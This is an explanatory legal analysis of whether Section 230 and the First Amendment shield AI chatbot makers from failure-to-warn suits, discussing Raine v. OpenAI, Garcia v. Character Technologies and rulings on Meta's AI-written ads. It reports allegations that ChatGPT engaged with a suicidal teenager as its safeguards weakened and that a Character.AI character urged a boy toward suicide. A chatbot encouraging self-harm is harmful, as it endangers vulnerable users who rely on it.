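# Section 230 and First Amendment defenses to failure-to-warn claims over AI outputs

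## What a failure-to-warn claim alleges and when the defenses are raised

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents sued OpenAI. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed in San Francisco, alleges among other things that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could endanger a teenager in distress and warned neither Adam nor his parents. A maker facing such a suit can argue that the First Amendment or Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute about online services, bars the claim.

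The Raines bring a failure-to-warn claim, which alleges that a maker knew or should have known of a danger in its product and did not adequately warn of it. Courts developed the rules for these claims in cases about drugs, asbestos and machinery. Plaintiffs now apply them to output, meaning the text, image or speech that a generative AI model produces in response to a user. These claims arise under state law, so the details vary by state. California's version matters a great deal for chatbots because OpenAI is based there and several families have sued there.

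### What the plaintiff has to prove

California recognizes two forms of the claim. In strict liability the plaintiff does not have to show that the maker was careless. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), a model jury instruction, lists what the plaintiff must prove instead:

1. The defendant made, distributed or sold the product.
2. The product had risks that were known, or knowable from generally accepted scientific knowledge, at the time.
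3. Those risks presented a substantial danger in foreseeable use or misuse.
4. Ordinary consumers would not have recognized them.
5. The defendant did not adequately warn of them.
6. The plaintiff suffered harm.
7. The lack of a sufficient warning was a substantial factor in causing it.

The negligence form, in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025), largely matches the strict-liability form but also requires that a reasonable manufacturer in the same position would have warned. The negligence claim therefore fails if a prudent seller could reasonably have stayed silent, whereas strict liability doesn't depend on whether the silence was reasonable. Knowledge matters in both. Strict liability holds a manufacturer to what an expert in the field would know, but it also lets the manufacturer show that nobody could have known of the risk at the time, which could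 matter a lot for a product as new as a chatbot.

The Raines plead failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. In the strict-liability count, they list four missing warnings: psychological dependency, harmful content, the limits of the safety features, and special dangers to minors. In the negligence count, they describe what a prudent company would have provided, including clear age restrictions, an explicit warning against substituting the chatbot for human relationships, and guidance for parents on monitoring their children's use. They also say a reasonable company would have disclosed that ChatGPT's protections degrade over long conversations. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who also died by suicide, plead both claims too, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

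Causation looks like the hardest element. A maker is not liable if the injury would have happened even with an adequate warning. The Raines say warnings would have led them to prevent or monitor Adam's use and made Adam more skeptical of the chatbot. A jury would have to believe that the family would have noticed and acted on such a warning about a product Adam had started using for schoolwork.

A design-defect claim, unlike a failure-to-warn claim, alleges that the maker built the product in an unreasonably dangerous way, whatever warnings came with it. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) sets out one California test, under which a design is defective if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected. The Raines also invoke the state's other test, which weighs the risks of a design against its benefits. A design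 claim faults OpenAI for what ChatGPT did in the conversation, so the fix is a different product, perhaps one that writes different output. A maker could meet a duty to warn by adding a notice and leaving every output unchanged.

Design-defect and failure-to-warn claims are not always easy to separate in a real complaint. The Raines allege that OpenAI removed a rule under which ChatGPT had refused to discuss suicide. They plead that removal as the defect in their design counts and as something OpenAI should have told users and families about in their warning counts. A judge ruling on either defense has to consider each use of that fact separately.

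### Warning users and warning others

The discussion so far concerns warnings to users about a product. Some plaintiffs instead argue that a technology company should have warned the police or a likely victim that a particular user was dangerous.

The duty to warn users comes from selling a product, but a duty to warn others requires an exception to the general rule that nobody must control or report another person's conduct. The best-known exception in California comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the state's Supreme Court required psychotherapists to use reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. That duty grew out of the relationship between therapist and patient, so a plaintiff who relied on it against a chatbot maker would have to show that the company has a comparable relationship with its users.

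Some cases fall in between. California's negligence rule extends the duty to warn about a product to people "endangered by its probable use", so a bystander can sometimes base a claim on a missing warning. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but no safety device notified his parents. Such a notice would have been about Adam, not ChatGPT, and the Raines plead its absence as a design defect.

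In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, whether Section 230 bars a failure-to-warn claim can depend on where the duty to warn comes from. In *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), an unpublished and non-precedential decision of November 3, three judges held that Section 230 barred a claim that Instagram carried no warning about sex traffickers among its users. They reasoned that any duty to warn of that general danger came from Meta's role as a publisher of other people's content. They distinguished *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), where the claim survived because the owner of a modeling website had learned from an outside source that certain men were using the site to find and assault women.

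Neither decision fits a warning about a chatbot's own output very well, since the danger the Raines describe came from ChatGPT, not another user. A claim that a chatbot maker should have reported a dangerous user is closer to these cases, because the company would often know of the danger only from what the user typed, which is information someone else provided. The First Amendment argument also changes, because a product label is a general message the law would require the maker to give everyone, whereas a report to the police gives a fact about one person to someone who can act on it.

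### How a statute and the Constitution enter a damages suit

Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a reader writes a defamatory letter, the victim can sue both the reader and a newspaper that prints it, but not a website that hosts it. As the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court recounts in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Congress was concerned that services facing tort liability for millions of users' posts might restrict what people could say. A service can still be liable for its own statements, so whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's provider depends largely on whose information the chatbot's output is.

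The First Amendment restrains government, but under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) it also applies to the Raines' suit, though they are private citizens suing a private company. In *Sullivan*, an Alabama jury had awarded a city commissioner $500,000 for libel, and the newspaper argued that the award violated its freedom of speech. Alabama's courts said the Constitution did not reach private lawsuits, but the Supreme Court held that a state court exercises state power when it awards damages under state law, even in a civil suit based on judge-made rules. An award against a chatbot maker for failing to warn would be state action in the same sense. The defendant can therefore raise a First Amendment defense, but the court must still decide whether the duty to warn burdens speech that the Constitution protects.

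### The stages of a case

A defendant can raise either defense several times in the same lawsuit, and what a ruling means depends on when the judge makes it.

| Stage | What the court considers | What a ruling decides | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss (a demurrer in California state courts) | The complaint alone, with its facts assumed true | If granted, the claim fails in law even on the plaintiff's version | If denied, whether the facts are true and whether the defense succeeds on the evidence |
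| Answer | Nothing yet; the defendant responds to the allegations and lists its defenses | Nothing | Everything |
| Summary judgment | Documents and testimony gathered in discovery | If granted, the undisputed facts settle the claim or the defense | If denied, usually a factual dispute that needs a trial |
| Trial | The evidence, under the judge's instructions on the law | Liability and damages | Whether the judge had the law right |
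| Post-trial motion | The trial record | Whether the verdict can stand | An appeals court's view of the same question |
| Appeal | The record and the rulings below | Whether the lower court made a legal error that matters | Most findings of fact, which appeals courts seldom disturb |

The first row causes the most confusion. A denied motion to dismiss means that the complaint, if true, describes at least one claim that the defense does not clearly defeat, not that the defense fails. The Massachusetts court, which refused to dismiss a state consumer-protection suit over Instagram, wrote that Meta had not shown it was entitled to Section 230 protection "at least at this preliminary stage of the litigation". A denial can still settle a point of law. The same court held that the statute protects services only against claims for harm from user-generated content, and lower courts in Massachusetts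 have to follow that reading.

Defendants can still raise Section 230 after a verdict. In June 2026, Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out a jury's verdict, arguing that Section 230 entitled it to win outright, according to *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* (Varona, 2026).

### California v. Meta: when a defendant can appeal

In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), No. 24-7032, decided on August 10, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense to liability and not an immunity from suit. In federal courts in the West, a defendant that loses a motion to dismiss based on Section 230 therefore cannot appeal immediately as of right and ordinarily has to wait, even if it thinks the judge was plainly wrong.

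The appeal came out of thousands of lawsuits over the design of Facebook and Instagram, brought together before one federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She had dismissed some claims under Section 230 and let others go ahead. After an early ruling, Meta asked her to certify an immediate appeal, which federal law allows if the trial judge agrees, and she refused. After later rulings, Meta appealed without asking her, and TikTok joined the appeal.

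Federal appeals courts normally hear appeals only from final decisions. Meta relied on an exception, the collateral order doctrine, which covers an order only if it (1) conclusively determines a question, (2) resolves an important issue completely separate from the merits, and (3) would be effectively unreviewable after final judgment. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the panel, found that the order in Meta's case met none of these conditions.

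Most of the opinion is about the third. A trial destroys a right not to stand trial, even if the defendant later wins, but an appeals court can still vindicate a defense to liability after trial by reversing the judgment. Nguyen treated Section 230 as a defense to liability. Meta's best textual support was the sentence "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. Meta argued that if the second half covers liability, the first must protect against the lawsuit itself. Nguyen read the sentence as an ordinary preemption clause, which displaces conflicting state law. "Cause of action" might cover suits for injunctions and "liability" might cover orders by state agencies, or Congress might just have repeated itself to be safe. The sentence was also added to the bill late, among what the conference report called "minor modifications", an unlikely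 place to create a rare immunity. Nguyen added that other statutes expressly grant immunity "from suit".

Nguyen conceded that the Ninth Circuit had described Section 230 as "immunity from suit" in earlier cases, but noted that none of those cases had decided whether a denial is immediately appealable. The only federal appeals court that had decided that question, the Tenth Circuit in 2016, reached the same result.

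On the second condition, the panel reasoned that the Section 230 defense cannot be separated from the merits, because a court must examine each claim and the duty behind it to apply the statute. On the first condition, the ruling on the failure-to-warn claims was not conclusive because it left the defense open. Gonzalez Rogers had voiced "skepticism" about whether the plaintiffs' "novel" warning theories could get past Section 230, and had let them proceed only "for now".

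In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Sophia Cope (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects that the cost will fall hardest on services much smaller than Meta. Cope argues that a small host will remove users' posts at the first legal threat if it must pay for discovery and perhaps a trial before it can win on its defense. EFF also faults the panel for treating words in the statute as having no effect, and for passing over *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which a larger panel of the same court said that Section 230 protects websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The opinion cites *Roommates* several times, but never for that passage.

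Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, argues that early dismissal is the whole value of the statute, because the threat of litigation is enough to make many sites take speech down. He cites *Roommates*, in which the company lost Section 230 protection for one feature and litigated for four more years before it won. Masnick also disputes the drafting history, relying on Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of the statute and says that the conference committee added the disputed sentence precisely to prevent litigation. He concedes that none of the other circuits' decisions squarely held that a denial of early dismissal is appealable.

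The objection about cost is a strong policy argument, and the history counts against the panel's decision. But neither quite meets the rule the panel applied, under which a right to avoid trial normally needs an explicit guarantee. Still, the text is open enough that the Massachusetts court had read it the other way four months earlier. Ifrah Law's *Meta's Bay State Blues* explains that the court relied on the same "no cause of action" sentence to allow Meta's immediate appeal under that state's counterpart to the collateral order doctrine. The court then rejected Meta's Section 230 defense.

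A chatbot maker's options for early review depend on where it is sued. In a federal court in the Ninth Circuit, a maker that loses a Section 230 motion must usually proceed to discovery unless the trial judge and the appeals court both agree to an early appeal. The Raines sued in a California state court, where *California v. Meta* does not govern appeals. A defendant there cannot appeal the loss of a demurrer as of right either, but it can ask a higher court for a writ, which that court may decline to issue.

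## Does Section 230 cover what a chatbot writes?

Section 230 probably does not protect a company from liability for most of what its chatbot writes, because the company's own model composes the text. Protection is more plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page or repeats what the user typed. The closest rulings concern advertisements that Meta's AI tools allegedly helped make, so a judge in a chatbot case has to apply them by analogy.

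A defendant must establish three things to win. Judge P. Casey Pitts listed them in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Dismiss* in a businessman's suit over scam advertisements:

1. The defendant provides an "interactive computer service".
2. Another "information content provider" provided the information at issue.
3. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

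Section 230 is an affirmative defense, so the defendant must prove all three elements. To survive a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff only has to plead facts that leave one of them open to dispute.

Chatbot makers should have little trouble showing that they provide an interactive computer service, which includes any service that gives multiple users access to a server. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, think the definition almost certainly covers chatbots that people use online. They are less sure about a model that runs entirely on the user's device. The main disputes are over who provided the information in the output and whether the claim treats the company as its publisher.

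### Whose information is the output?

An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information", so two parties can both be providers of the same text. A user who types a prompt may be partly responsible for the answer, but that doesn't protect the company if it is partly responsible too.

Taken literally, the definition would strip protection from a website that corrects its users' spelling. The Ninth Circuit avoided that result in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) with the material contribution test, under which a service helps develop unlawful content only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com required people looking for housing to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and its software used the answers to match them. The court denied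 the site protection for the questionnaire, which allegedly led to illegal housing discrimination, but protected it for an open comments box where users wrote whatever they liked.

The test fits a failure-to-warn claim awkwardly because a chatbot's reply to a distressed teenager, unlike a discriminatory listing, may not be unlawful in itself. The plaintiff complains that the reply was dangerous and that nobody warned of the danger. A court would presumably ask whether the company contributed to whatever made the reply harmful. Henderson and colleagues describe the test broadly enough to allow that question, since they ask who contributed the material that made the content "illegal or actionable".

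The result of the test depends on what kind of text the chatbot produced. A verbatim quotation from a web page is the easiest to protect. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, protected Google for the automatic snippets in its search results because the words came from the pages themselves. Henderson and colleagues expect similar treatment for an AI system that only quotes. But they also describe a system that was asked what to do during a seizure and quoted the part of a medical website that listed what *not* to do. Every word came from the website, but the selection reversed the meaning, and a court might well hold the company responsible.

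Section 230 is harder to apply when a chatbot summarizes its sources. A company can argue that a close paraphrase of someone else's page deserves the same protection as a search snippet, which can also be a summary. But a model that combines several retrieved pages can add claims that appear in none of them, and a citation beside an invented claim makes the claim more convincing. A court would have to work out how much of the harmful passage came from the sources and how much the model added.

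There is also a decent argument that Section 230 covers a user's own words when the chatbot repeats them, since the user provided them. Much depends on what the chatbot adds. If a user writes that nobody would miss him and the chatbot replies that he is right, the agreement is new text, and a plaintiff would sue over that text.

The claim to Section 230 protection is weakest for new text, which is most of what a chatbot writes. Henderson and colleagues conclude that Section 230 will not protect a company from liability for content that its model generates in response to a prompt. They also point out that safety work may weaken a company's defense by giving it more control over what its model writes. Companies often hire contractors to write or refine example answers, which makes the output look more like the company's own speech. Ratings from ordinary users weaken the defense less.

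### The early debate

Much of the best-known commentary dates from 2023, before the rulings on AI-made advertisements. In *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023), Matt Perault, a technology-policy scholar, took much the same view as Henderson and colleagues. The statute's drafters, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, also said that year that it does not cover chatbots, although courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after they wrote it.

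People often cite Justice Neil Gorsuch on this side too. At the February 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations, Gorsuch said that artificial intelligence "generates poetry, it generates polemics today" and that such content "is not protected". But he immediately added "let's assume that's right" and asked about recommendations, so the remark was a premise for a question, not a considered view. The Supreme Court never returned to it. *The Changing Landscape of AI Regulation in the United States* (2025) recounts that the justices decided the case in a three-page opinion that left the reach of Section 230 open.

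Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made the best-known case for Section 230 protection in a 2023 Techdirt article. On this view, a chatbot derives its output from text other people wrote and a prompt a user typed. Courts protect search engines and autocomplete, which also rearrange other people's words by algorithm. Supporters add that some output reproduces training text word for word.

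The Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* replies that this "remix" argument should fail when the false statement existed nowhere before the chatbot published it. That answer works well in a libel case but less well for a claim like the Raines', because dangerous information about self-harm is often already online. A better answer is that the argument would also mean that a human ghostwriter, who draws on other people's writing and follows a client's instructions, has no part in creating the book, which nobody would accept.

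### What courts have done with AI tools

In *Forrest*, the Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest sued Meta after scammers impersonated him in Facebook ads for fraudulent investments. He alleged that Meta's software mixed and matched the scammers' images, video and text, and that another tool used generative AI to make ads more appealing. Meta answered that the scammers had created the ads. Judge Pitts held that he could not resolve this disagreement on the complaint alone, and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

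Pitts acknowledged that the complaint was vague about how the tools worked. In *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that other judges would have demanded specifics about what Meta added. He also complains that courts have relied on the phrase "neutral tools" since *Roommates.com* without defining it. His first objection limits how much *Forrest* can support, because software that adds music or animation to an ad is quite different from software that writes a false claim.

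Forrest also sued for failure to warn, and Pitts dismissed that count, though not under Section 230. Pitts treated any failure to warn about ads that Meta had helped produce as part of the ordinary negligence claim, which survived. The rest of the count concerned warnings about other people's content, and Forrest had not clearly alleged a relationship that would require Meta to give them. Pitts allowed him to amend.

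The case has since shown that the defense can depend heavily on technical records. In August 2026, according to Goldman, the court found Meta grossly negligent for failing to preserve data about how its tools altered the ads. Where complete delivery data is missing, the court will now infer that every alteration the software created appeared in an ad that people saw. A chatbot maker that expects to argue that its output came from someone else has good reason to keep records of the sources and prompts behind that output.

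Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the same federal district considered clearer allegations in *Bouck v. Meta*, decided on March 24, 2026. Investors lost money on a Chinese penny stock that scammers promoted through Facebook and Instagram. The investors alleged that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that writes and illustrates variations of an ad with generative AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of the court's reasoning.

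Seeborg drew on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked the tool for an ad about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced some ads that repeated the phrase and others with new wording, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written those lines without the user's inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". He therefore refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

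That reasoning applies easily to chatbots. Under it, a prompt is inspiration for the new text, which directly answers the argument that the user is the real author. Goldman (2026), who generally defends Section 230, writes in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the ruling can be read to mean that the statute does not cover anything new a model outputs, as opposed to material it repeats verbatim.

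Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day (Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend*, 2026). Financial advisers whose names and faces appeared in similar scam ads alleged that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads, but not that Meta had helped write them. He held that Section 230 barred claims based on the ads' content because the scammers alone had created it.

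*Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) also depended on who had provided the content. Jeremy Ryan, who sold digital art, sued X for suspending seven accounts and argued that Section 230 did not protect the company because it used AI for moderation. Judge William Orrick disagreed. In the passages Goldman quotes in *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230*, Orrick reasoned that the content on the accounts was Ryan's, whether a person or an AI system decided to suspend them.

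*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the lower courts' conclusions as "varying". The decisions are still consistent with each other, because the AI played a different role in each case. X used AI to decide what to do with a user's posts, while Meta's tools allegedly wrote part of the ads. A chatbot's reply is much closer to the ads, since the chatbot writes it.

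These are trial-court decisions, which do not bind other judges, and none concerned a chatbot's warnings. The judges in *Forrest* and *Bouck* ruled on the pleadings, so neither found that Meta's tools had in fact written anything unlawful.

*Bouck* did not last long either. On June 11, Seeborg dismissed it under a federal statute that bars many state-law class actions over false statements about securities. The investors had gotten past Section 230 by alleging that Meta helped write the ads. Meta successfully argued that, if so, they were suing over Meta's own false statements, and the statute bars such a suit. The statute does not apply to suits over death or injury, but a chatbot plaintiff runs a similar risk because a company that cannot attribute the output to someone else may claim it as its own protected speech.

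### Does a warning claim treat the company as a publisher?

The Section 230 defense fails if the chatbot's maker materially contributed to the harmful output. Whether the claim treats the company as a publisher matters most when the output repeats someone else's content, for example when a chatbot quotes a forum post that encourages self-harm. A plaintiff can then still defeat the defense by showing that the claim does not treat the company as the post's publisher.

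Under *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a court first looks at where the legal duty comes from. Section 230 does not apply if the duty comes from something separate from publishing, such as a contract. The court then looks at what the duty would require the company to do. If the company could comply only by monitoring other people's content, Section 230 bars the claim. The Northern District of California quotes *Calise* in its *Order to Show Cause* in another suit against Meta.

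Four Ninth Circuit decisions show how this works for product and warning claims:

| Case | Source of the danger | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) | Men who used a modeling website to find and assault women | Allowed the failure-to-warn claim |
| *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) | A Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged fast driving | Allowed the negligent-design claim |
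| *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024) | Bullying messages that teenagers received through an anonymous messaging app | Barred the design and warning claims; allowed claims over the company's false promises |
| *Doe v. Grindr* (2025) | Adults who met an underage boy on a dating app and assaulted him | Barred the design and warning claims |

In *Lemmon*, Snap had built the allegedly dangerous filter itself. The parents of two young men who died in a high-speed crash could pursue their claim without blaming Snap for anything a user had posted, and Snap could have met its duty by changing the filter. In *Bride*, by contrast, the danger came from what other users wrote. The court reasoned that claiming Yolo failed to warn of bullying messages amounted to blaming it for not moderating them.

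*Internet Brands* is harder to reconcile with *Bride* and *Grindr*, because in all three cases the danger came from other people. The court in *Internet Brands* stressed that the company could have warned women without changing or reviewing any user's post, and that the warning would have been the company's own statement. Both points also apply to a warning label on Yolo or Grindr.

The later decisions deal with this by focusing on what the company knew. As Seeborg summarized the rule in *Suddeth*, a service can have a duty to warn when it is aware of a "known conspiracy operating independent of the site's publishing function", but not merely because people use the service for illegal purposes. This makes *Internet Brands* a fairly narrow exception, because the company's knowledge in that case came from outside the site. The Ninth Circuit applied the same distinction when it rejected the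 Instagram trafficking claim in November 2026. The distinction is workable, but it does not account for the fact that a company can give a general warning without monitoring anyone.

Under these cases, the result would not be the same for every warning the Raines say was missing. Psychological dependency and the limits of ChatGPT's safety features are dangers of the product itself, so a claim over those warnings resembles the one in *Lemmon*. A claim over the warning about harmful content is closer to the one in *Bride*, but only if the content came from someone other than OpenAI. A claim over the warning about special dangers to minors could resemble either, depending on which danger the plaintiff proves.

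How the company learned of the danger should help plaintiffs in most of these cases. A chatbot maker learns about dependency or failing safeguards largely by testing its own model, which has little to do with publishing anyone's content. Plaintiffs have a weaker argument if the only evidence of danger is what other people posted or typed. Tran (2025) argues, in a note about social media, that courts should give more weight to a company's superior knowledge in deciding whether it has a duty to warn. That would help plaintiffs establish the duty under state law, but they would still have to overcome a Section 230 defense.

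The Ninth Circuit has not settled how far Section 230 limits claims that a company failed to warn about a feature the statute protects. In *California v. Meta*, Meta argued that a company cannot be liable for failing to warn about such a feature. The injured users argued in their brief (Gupta Wessler, 2025) that Meta had not shown that the statute limits their warning theory. The court dismissed the appeal without deciding the point.

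Some Ninth Circuit judges want to narrow Section 230 generally. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), Judge Ryan Nelson wrote that the court had strayed from the statute's original meaning, and another judge urged the full court to reconsider the statute's protection for recommendations. Neither opinion changes the law, but a chatbot maker that relies on a broad reading of *Bride* or *Grindr* cannot count on that reading to last.

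### The federal bills

Congress could settle much of this by statute. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Fortune (2025) describes as an attempt to exclude generative AI from the statute's protection. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It is weak evidence that Section 230 already covers AI, because legislators often introduce bills to confirm what they think the law already is. Still, Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the bill suggests some possibility of coverage, and a defendant might argue that nobody would propose such an exclusion unless the statute already covered AI.

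The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law, including for failure to warn. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. If Congress created such a claim, Section 230 would be harder to use as a defense to it, because courts generally apply the later and more specific of two conflicting statutes.

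## Does a duty to warn burden protected speech?

The First Amendment defense is weaker against a failure-to-warn claim than against a claim over what a chatbot wrote, because a company can add a warning and leave every output unchanged. To win, the company has to show that the output is protected speech and that damages for a missing warning would either burden that speech or force the company to say something it has a constitutional right not to say. The best-known ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), left open whether output is speech and did not consider whether a warning would burden it.

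### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app, which lets people chat with AI characters, was rated for ages 12 and over. *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, recounts his mother's allegations, which Judge Anne Conway had to take as true. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, became addicted within a couple of months and quit his school basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked a character what it would think if he came home to it right then. The character urged him to, and he died by suicide soon after.

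His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google for failure to warn and defective design, among other claims. Character Technologies asked Conway to dismiss all the claims. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025) summarizes the company's main arguments: courts had repeatedly dismissed suits that blamed media companies for a young person's suicide or violence, users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, and product liability law did not cover services or ideas. The company relied on old cases about songs and role-playing games and wrote that "the medium makes no difference", according to Courthouse News.

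Calvert does not describe a Section 230 argument, and Conway's order does not mention the statute. The company appears not to have raised it, so *Garcia* is not authority for or against a Section 230 defense.

In an order that Garcia (2025) attached to her Senate statement, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Conway accepted part of the First Amendment argument. She held that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, usually called listeners' rights. A litigant normally cannot assert someone else's rights, but the Supreme Court has often let sellers assert their customers' rights. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, a beer vendor challenged a law that stopped her from selling to men under 21 but not to women of the same age. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position because Garcia's suit would restrict what the company could supply. As Calvert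 had pointed out before the ruling, relying on listeners' rights lets a court avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its makers are speaking.

The company still had to show that the output was speech, and Conway found its analogies undeveloped. One was to video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. The company had mostly asserted that a chatbot resembled a video game without explaining how.

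Conway then turned to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited how social media platforms moderate posts. The majority treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry as expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed but questioned whether any human would have made an expressive choice if a platform told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and left the tool to determine what was hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like Barrett's example, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

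Conway declined to decide whether the outputs are speech. Courthouse News nevertheless reported that Conway had said the company's language models are not speech, and the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, described the outputs as "not protected speech". Both overstate the order, which left the company free to argue the point again with evidence.

Conway also separated defects in the app from ideas expressed in it, though she did so under Florida's product liability law, not the First Amendment. She treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned things like the lack of age checks, the lack of a reporting mechanism and the characters' human mannerisms, but not to the extent that they concerned ideas or expressions. The mannerisms are an awkward fit, since a character that types "Uhm" or insists it is a real person does so in words. The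 company's failure to warn about the app's dangers is an easier case, because a warning from the company would be separate from anything a character wrote.

The failure-to-warn claim survived a challenge on causation. The defendants argued that Garcia had not alleged monitoring Sewell's use of technology or routinely reading software warnings. In Florida, a warning claim fails if the plaintiff didn't read the label or already knew the risk. But Conway knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings, and Garcia had alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of its dangers.

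Character Technologies and Google asked Conway to certify an immediate appeal. Several groups supported them, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, EFF, and the technology trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025). The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025) argued in its brief that early rulings on new technology tend to last. It cited a 1997 appeals court decision that read Section 230 broadly, a reading that hundreds of courts later adopted.

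In July 2025, Conway refused to let Character.AI and Google appeal immediately. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports that she thought the case would go forward even if the companies won on appeal. FIRE had argued that a ruling for the companies might end the case.

The parties settled *Garcia* in January 2026, leaving it without an appellate ruling. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reports that the settlements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas.

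### Was Conway right to doubt that output is speech?

FIRE mainly argues that arranging words into intelligible messages is speech, whatever tool someone uses. It says developers express themselves through their choices in training and fine-tuning a model, and users through their prompts. Conway observed in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person with constitutional rights, and FIRE objects that nobody had claimed it was.

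A developer that claims AI output as its own expression under the First Amendment will find it very hard to argue under Section 230 that someone else provided it. The developer can avoid most of that problem by relying instead on users' right to receive the output.

The American Enterprise Institute commentary *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) objects to Conway's use of Barrett's concurrence. Barrett was writing about a platform's editorial choices over other people's posts, whereas Character Technologies was relying on its users' right to receive new text. The objection is strong because the Supreme Court relied on the recipients' rights, not the foreign senders', in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If listeners' rights can support a First Amendment claim on their own, the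 lack of a human speaker matters much less. Barrett's doubt is more relevant when a company claims the output as its own speech.

TLPC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued before the ruling that AI output lacks human intent and that copyright law likewise denies protection to work without a human author. The copyright comparison is weak because the First Amendment protects people who state bare facts, even though nobody can copyright those facts. TLPC also argued that the question needs a factual record. This argument is more persuasive when a developer asserts its own speech rights, since evidence could show how much the company shaped what its model wrote.

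An appeals court would probably hold that users have a First Amendment interest in receiving most chatbot text. To defeat a failure-to-warn claim on that ground, the company would still have to show that a duty to warn burdens that interest.

### Earlier suits over books, games and songs

Chatbot makers cite older cases in which courts rejected lawsuits over injuries or deaths blamed on a publication. Several of these cases were decided on tort law, so they support a First Amendment defense less than they first appear to.

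In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. They argued that the publisher should at least have warned readers that the book was incomplete or that nobody had checked it. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim under tort law. Product liability covered the physical book but not the ideas in it, and a publisher with no duty to investigate a book's accuracy could not know what to warn about. First Amendment values made the court reluctant to create a new duty, but it did not decide the case on that ground.

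In *Winter*, Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, whereas a chatbot maker may already know about a danger from testing its own model. The court also accepted that aeronautical charts are products and suggested that software might be a product too if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

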